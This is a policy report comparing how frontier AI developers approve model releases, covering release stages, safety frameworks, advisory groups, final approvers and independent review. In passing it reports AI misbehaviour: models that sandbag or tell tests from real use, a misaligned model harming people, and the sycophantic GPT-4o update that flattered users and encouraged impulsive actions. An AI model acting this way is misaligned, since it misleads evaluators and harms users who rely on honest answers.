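# How AI developers approve the release of advanced models, and how that compares with independent review

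## What a release decision involves

Companies that build advanced AI models mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough for other people to use. In a release decision, a company chooses whether to make a model available to people outside the team that built it, and on what conditions. The conditions can matter as much as the choice to release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies in 2025 could not use pre-release tests to rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help in developing weapons, but released the models with extra safeguards.

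This report covers frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, whereas many older AI systems did a single job. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen organisations signed, defined "frontier" models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as models improve. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covered models more powerful overall than any then released, and named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models for comparison. New York's AI safety law uses company size instead, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the cut-off as $500 million in annual revenue.

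### From training to the public

A developer first trains the model. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model announced in 2019 and tiny by present standards, by adjusting 1.5 billion numbers until the program was good at predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Developers now keep working on a model after this initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to such post-training, which includes refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. As a result, there may be no obvious moment when the model is finished and ready for someone to approve. Two versions with the same initial training can have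 different abilities, so a test of the earlier one may be a poor guide to the later one.

The developer's own staff and systems can then start to use the model. This internal deployment may come before public release or replace it, and outsiders may not know about it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of giving access to a model on a scale from closed to open. At the most closed end, only a select group inside the company knows that the model exists.

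A limited release to a chosen group of customers or testers often follows. It gives the developer time to watch for abuse and study possible harms while there are few users. Solaiman found no standard length for this stage, and thought that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

General release means access for the public or for any paying customer. The developer may offer the model through a website or app, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers at the open end of Solaiman's scale publish everything, including training data and code, as the BigScience research community did with its language model BLOOM.

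Models keep changing after general release. The developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools, let customers customise it or open another channel of access. OpenAI, for example, first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 only through its own interface, then added an API seven months later. Each change gives people something they did not have before, so each is a release decision, even if the company does not treat it as one. Not every model goes through every stage, since some never leave the company and others go to the public without a limited release.

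### Why release is hard to reverse

How far a developer can reverse a release depends mainly on where the weights are. If the model is hosted, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can log those requests, limit their number, close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the usual name for this arrangement, "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane, and points out that the developer makes all these choices about its own interface. In describing its safety practices, OpenAI (2024) gave this kind of control as a reason for offering its models as services.

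Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and leave out any filters the developer supplied. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on examples they choose, until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied the company's 2025 open-weight models, says that OpenAI could not add safeguards later or revoke access if determined attackers did this.

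A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to make the important choices well before launch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists decisions that cannot be revised once the weights are public, including what goes into the training data. It also cites evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. On that view, the developer should judge the model by what it can do without safeguards, while still deciding how large to make it. Monitoring after release will not help much, because copies are hard to trace once they spread.

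Weights released to a limited group can also spread further than the developer intended. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Solaiman considered restrictions on downloadable models generally unreliable because researchers share files with colleagues, though she thought the restrictions still made access somewhat harder.

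Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use, but it cannot recall the software that users have already written with the model, the security flaws they have found or the text they have circulated. It also harms customers who have built products on the model and the developer that sold it to them, and that harm is likely to grow with time. Still, developers have much more control over a hosted model than over published weights, and this matters more if tests before release miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If testing misses a problem in a hosted model, the developer can correct it after launch, at least for future use.

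### Who does what in an approval

At any company, someone has to gather the evidence about a model, someone weighs it and gives advice, someone approves or refuses the release, and someone may be able to overrule that decision. For example, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) assigned these jobs respectively to a Preparedness team, a Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or a delegate, and the board of directors.

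The people who gather evidence run evaluations, which are set tests of what a model can do, and organise red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer publishes much of what they find in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that normally comes out at release. Advisers compare the findings with the company's safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Such a framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are predetermined levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

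Sign-off is the formal approval a model needs before launch, and the final approver is the person or body that decides whether to give it. No safeguard works perfectly, so approving a launch also means accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. An adviser's objection is a recommendation and doesn't prevent the launch, but the final approver's objection does, unless someone higher up reverses the decision.

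A company's board can have authority over its safety rules without taking part in decisions about whether to release particular models. Anthropic's board had approved the company's first safety framework when it was published (Anthropic, 2023), and any change needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another body in Anthropic's governance.

People outside the company could in principle do any of these jobs. Independent review is assessment by people who don't work for the developer and whose findings the developer can't overrule. It may include the power to stop a release, but very often it does not.

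### How much power an outsider can have

Outside bodies differ more in what they can do when the developer disagrees with them than in their expertise. Their powers are as follows, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Sees a report. The developer does the testing and the outsider reads about it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois adds independent audits of compliance.

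2. Tests the model. The outsider gets access, ideally before release, and runs its own evaluations. Where no law requires access, the developer grants it as a favour. Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit of 2023 to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report of April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Asked whether voluntary pledges were enough, the UK government answered that the agreements reached in Seoul spoke for themselves.

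3. Publishes findings. The outsider can tell the public what it found, and the developer cannot edit the verdict. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) is an example. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, examined how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could retrain its open-weight models to do harm. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 and gave METR its reasons for declining the rest; METR thought that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six of the most urgent.

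4. Delays release. The developer has to wait, for example until an evaluation is complete. Several bipartisan bills in the US Congress would make evaluation before deployment compulsory, but according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, none has become law.

5. Forbids release. The outsider's no is final, whatever the developer thinks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill, first reported by Reuters, that would give the US government this power.

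An outsider who reads, tests or publishes can only try to persuade the developer. A developer that expects an embarrassing report might well postpone a launch, but the decision is still its own. An outsider with a stronger power may also lack a weaker one. For example, a tester may have agreed to keep its results confidential, and a government could forbid a model that none of its officials has examined.

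### How self-approval became the norm

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. AI researchers usually published their models, and *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported a largely negative response from academics in the field, some of whom suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention. OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months, while four outside research organisations studied the unreleased version. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it gained little more than time. The partners' evidence did influence the decision. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write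 propaganda. A Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites that small difference as a reason for going ahead. But OpenAI chose the stages, the partners and the criteria, and made the final decision. Four years later, Solaiman wrote that there was still no standards body for such choices and that developers largely made them alone.

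Governments at first asked companies to make more promises but left release decisions to them. In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their most powerful models before major public releases, and to publish reports on the results. The commitments carry no penalties and give outsiders no say over a launch. The companies meant them to hold until regulation on the same subjects arrived. That September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety levels modelled on those for labs that handle dangerous germs and pledged a pause if the company's models outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes these as protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". Anthropic compared the policy with the testing that cars and aircraft undergo before sale, though in this case the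 approval came from the company's own board. OpenAI published its framework in December. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks of their own. Each would set the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and would not deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Each company would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was low enough.

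Government intervention in releases began only in 2026. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's arrangements with developers as a "de facto" licensing system, under a framework the administration had not made public.

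## Which launches are reviewed, and on what evidence

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), OpenAI first judges whether a launch could plausibly involve a dangerous new ability. It gathers the full set of evidence for a safety review only if the answer is yes.

### What the framework covers

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, for models that would make an existing danger considerably worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create an unprecedented danger. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives people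 with only basic training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

The framework covers a launch if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing safeguards report deals with the risks. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. The framework also covers a change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the old reports out of date. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if they bring an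 unexpectedly large gain in ability.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, settles doubtful cases. In effect, OpenAI has to predict whether a model might cross a threshold before running the tests that would show whether it does. This is reasonable for a company that ships many small updates, because fully testing each one would take staff away from the models most likely to be dangerous. But if OpenAI wrongly predicts that an update won't cross a threshold, it skips the tests that would reveal the mistake, and an "unexpectedly" large gain will go unnoticed unless somebody tests the update another way. The framework does not say what testing a launch outside its scope should get.

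The framework excludes some risks regardless of the model. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations. Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote for specific regulatory obligations.

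### From automated tests to a Capabilities Report

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new frontier model that is good at biology. The first tests are automated, and OpenAI calls them Scalable Evaluations because it can run them on every covered model at its current pace of releases. The biology tests cover five stages, from the initial idea for a weapon to releasing the weapon, and include questions on fixing laboratory problems. They also check whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online.

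Automated tests can't measure whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so they measure things that should go along with that ability. OpenAI therefore gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The framework doesn't list these scores, so outsiders can't use it to work out how close a model came to them.

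The testers try to find out how much help a determined attacker could extract from the model. They therefore use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, rather than the one customers will get. They run it at its most powerful settings, with the best available "scaffolds" (software around the model that lets it use tools, plan and retry). If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, the testers should also try fine-tuning the model.

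Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because testers may have missed a prompt or scaffold that would let it do more, and someone else might find it months after launch. The model could also do worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the framework, testers should then find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI also says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

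If a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, a low score cannot show that the model is below the High threshold. Yet when the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but the framework specifies no margin for it. How cautious the procedure is therefore depends largely on how low OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds.

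The test scores go into a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how to read them, such as a weakness in a test. The advisory group reads the report and makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve biologists trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. These are slower and more expensive than automated tests, and are used partly to check the automated results. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only where it thinks a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

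### The Safeguards Report and the group's three options

If the model has reached High capability, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, shows how well those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The report should also state any notable limitations of the information.

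For our biology model, the main worry would be a user who wants to make a weapon. OpenAI could argue that the model refuses to help such a user and resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals), that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as how much effort expert attackers needed to break the refusals, or how quickly staff respond to a monitoring alert. The framework has a similar list of arguments for a misaligned model, one that might cause the harm by itself. The company might argue that the model cannot act for long without human direction, or that people and other AI systems reliably detect and stop harmful actions.

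Before 2025, OpenAI relied on rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses a test question may still answer it after a jailbreak. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's safety framework, so by 2025 both companies separated evidence about what a model can do from evidence about its safeguards.

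After reading the Safeguards Report, the advisory group can:

1. say that it is confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment;
2. ask for further tests of whether the safeguards work;
3. find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones, or different conditions of release, that would be sufficient.

The list does not include a plain recommendation against release. The third option comes closest, but even then the group is supposed to look for a way to launch. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership makes the decision, whatever the group recommends.

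For major launches, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for deploying. The framework sets no deadline, so OpenAI could publish this information after releasing the model and still comply.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The reason is marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what is already there. If attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still restrict legitimate users.

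To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival system exists and lacks comparable protection, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

These conditions should prevent OpenAI from quietly changing its safeguards, but they do not set a minimum. OpenAI's safeguards have to be stronger than those of the less careful company, which could be very weak. If several developers adopted the same clause, each might lower its safeguards a little in turn. The condition on overall risk is meant to stop this, and perhaps it would, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and each small increase might look negligible. Then again, a company that kept expensive safeguards after they had stopped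 preventing any harm would achieve little beyond setting an example. I think the disagreement is mostly about how often a rival's model makes a safeguard pointless, which is an empirical question whose answer will differ between, say, hacking and biology.

In an ordinary review, the advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce a change only if it is a formal adjustment under the clause, so outsiders may not learn how much a competitor's model influenced a particular approval unless OpenAI says so in its published reasons.

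### The framework meets a Critical model

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. The framework required the company to halt further development of a model that reached Critical in any of the three kinds of ability until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was still promising to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, made Astra the first model the company designated Critical.

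Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The title refers to a security incident in July involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face. But some Astra training and evaluations that met new security requirements went ahead. Whether this was the halt described in the framework depends on whether those requirements count as the safeguards that OpenAI had to specify first.

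OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this type continues, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

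### GPT-4.1: a launch outside the scope

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models with improved coding, without a system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). When CyberScoop asked for clarification for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the framework's scope clause and cited a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise safety tests for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier.

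This reply is consistent with the framework. A model that is weaker than others the company already offers is less likely to bring a new danger of mass casualties. But customers have other reasons to want a safety report, such as learning how well a model follows security rules. SplxAI, which sells AI security testing, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 such rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse.

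SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and it had written the original instructions for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 did better after SplxAI's researchers spent four to five hours writing new instructions based on OpenAI's advice. The test still shows a change that mattered to businesses, many of which would probably upgrade without rewriting their instructions. But it is unrelated to biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so it does not show that OpenAI misapplied its scope rule.

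Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. He thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to keep it without following it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had dropped one. The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 left outsiders with no published account of what OpenAI had tested, but it is not evidence that the model went untested.

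### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: evidence after release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in late March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. The release came without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's promises. Google had signed the White House commitments, which called for such reports, and had agreed at Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks.

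Google told reporters on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April, and an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google said in the card that it would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, in this case after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The technical report appeared in late June.

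Google's timetable made the detailed evidence due at the end of the preview, not when the public first got access to the model. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Among other things, they asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would close the gap, which matters because people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

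Another objection in the letter was that Google would not say whether government bodies had tested the model. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, records in its timeline that Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card on 28 April without naming them. Google replied, Nolan reported, that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement gave no date for the institute's tests.

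OpenAI also published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out research on the web, weeks after releasing the tool. Late publication does not show that either company ran its tests late. But before launch, nobody outside a company can question evidence that the company has not published, and by the time it appears, the users who might have acted on it are already using the model.

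xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no published safety testing at all. The day before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said separately that the system had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix it, but according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025), nobody mentioned the episode in the hour-long launch demonstration. Fortune (2025) asked xAI whether a system card existed or would come later, and got no answer. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones at Seoul, which included transparency about risk assessments.

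Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes two researchers who criticised the launch. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless", and an OpenAI researcher made similar complaints. Both worked for rivals of xAI, but anyone could check the central fact that no document was available.

xAI later published its first model card and a risk management framework with numerical conditions for release. One was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The other condition was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and the same post says that xAI did not report whether it had met it. A fixed number is easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's holistic judgment, but only if the company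 publishes the result, and it helps only if the test measures the right thing. By April 2026 xAI was publishing more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses the model's abilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update: when favourable numbers won

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which the company says had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

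OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days. The first and shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to training that had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, added that some of the company's own testers had noticed something wrong before the launch.

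The training included reinforcement learning, in which the developer's reward signals score the model's answers and the model learns to write more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thought the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI's staff tested it separately, but combining them may have caused the problem.

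The update then went through the normal checks. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to launch. Experienced staff talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

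The automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company decided to launch based on the favourable results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

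The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. The expert testers were the only people in the process who could easily have noticed this problem, because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

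OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which did not say in either how many testers had doubts, how large the A/B test was or who decided to launch. The second is more believable because it is an admission against the company's interest. The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped, since it does not track flattery and an update to a model's personality would hardly count as a jump in dangerous capability.

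OpenAI changed its ordinary launch process instead. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results looked good. For some launches, it planned to have volunteers try the model and give feedback in an extra "alpha" phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not say how serious those doubts would have to be to stop a launch.

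## Who gives final approval inside each developer

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own managers ordinarily decide whether to release a model, though both boards have some power over the result. For launches under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee gives final approval. OpenAI did not say who had decided to launch the GPT-4o update when it explained what went wrong with it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

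### OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group completes its review and sends a recommendation with its reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designated person. That person makes the go/no-go decision, accepts the residual risk, and is responsible for providing the resources that the framework needs, such as those for extra work on safeguards. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

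The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says keeps some continuity while bringing in fresh perspectives. A member who wants to stay therefore depends on the person whose launch plans the group is assessing. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

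The group decides whether the framework covers a launch when that is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to derive its capability thresholds. However, it can only advise on the launch itself. OpenAI says its leaders can make decisions without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

This clause presumably exists to stop advisers from blocking a launch by never finishing their recommendation. But OpenAI attaches no conditions to it, such as requiring that the group has first missed a deadline. OpenAI also doesn't need the clause for emergencies, because the framework has a separate fast track in which the group handles a report urgently and the chair coordinates with the leadership.

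Outsiders would have trouble finding out that the chief executive had overruled the group, because OpenAI does not promise to publish the group's recommendation for a major launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The framework does not require OpenAI to name the person who made the decision, and it does not restrict whom the chief executive may designate to make it. A delegate could be a safety specialist or the head of the product about to launch.

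### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, already included most of these rights. OpenAI also said there, in almost the same words, that the group could not filibuster a decision. That version differed in the arrangements around the decision.

Under the 2023 version, the leadership was to appoint the advisers in consultation with the board, and the board was to receive documentation automatically, including a monthly report from the Preparedness team. The 2025 version does not mention consultation. It gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. The committee is therefore less likely to discover a problem it doesn't already suspect, though it may do just as well when it does suspect one.

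OpenAI had also planned to make reports and decisions visible to employees, with redactions, but employees now have to request a summary. The first version called for qualified, independent third parties to audit the evaluations, either at intervals set by the advisory group or when the leadership or board asked. The 2025 version has no such general requirement.

The chief executive's discretion over the result also grew. Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the model's risk score, measured with safeguards in place, was "medium" or below. A model with dangerous abilities could still qualify if safeguards lowered its score enough, but a chief executive who wanted to launch a model with a score of "high" would have had to break or change a published rule. OpenAI replaced that rule with the "sufficiently minimize" standard, under which the chief executive can disagree with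 advisers about whether a risk is sufficiently small without breaking any rule.

The chief executive can probably change the rules too. Under the 2025 version, the advisory group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation. The leadership then decides, as in the standard decision process, and the board can reverse the decision.

### Anthropic: two approvers and a periodic report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, assigns final approval to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for implementing the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and deployment plans can go ahead, based on a Risk Report and comments on it. In-house specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods,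 and Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for comments too. The chief executive and the officer inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after making their decision.

Anthropic makes an exception for marginal-risk arguments. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. OpenAI's clause on rival models requires no extra approver. Anthropic's exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the marginal-risk argument the most tempting. However, the exception depends on someone recognising that the argument played "a major role", and the policy does not assign that judgment to anyone outside management.

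Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each new model, so a model may launch between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, so the officer should have a say in such a launch too.

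Anthropic's policy has no procedure for breaking a tie if the chief executive wants to launch a model and the officer refuses. Since the two make the determination together, either could presumably block a launch, but Anthropic does not state this. It also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer's veto is a weak check. The officer has a great deal of power in other ways, since they interpret the policy, propose changes to it and receive reports that the company has broken it.

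About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers check whether the right people approved the right documents, but not whether the approvals were wise.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause limited what its approvers could agree to. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the pledge covered both development and deployment, and adequate safeguards had to be in place before a model reached the next safety level. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some flexibility. If a model needed the third level of safeguards and the company could not implement them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

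Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. The remaining duty to delay applies only when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed until it had one. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

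A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also counts if AI progress has become twice as fast as the fastest extended progress seen without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause. Being able to help novices make biological weapons would not be enough on its own. Anthropic promises to maintain specific safeguards against that danger, but the duty to delay does not cover it.

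Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. If Anthropic is right that its rivals would carry on, pausing would reduce its influence and might not lower the total danger much.

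The duty lapses in a close race, which is also when managers are under the most pressure to launch. Whether it applies depends on Anthropic's own belief about its lead. A rival could adopt the same clause and reason the same way, and each company would then continue because of the other. Anthropic has made further conditional commitments meant to prevent this if its competitors can show that they are taking safety seriously. How convincing the change is depends largely on two predictions for which there is little evidence: whether a pause by one leading company would lead others or governments to act, and whether a company that kept racing would use its position to make the industry safer.

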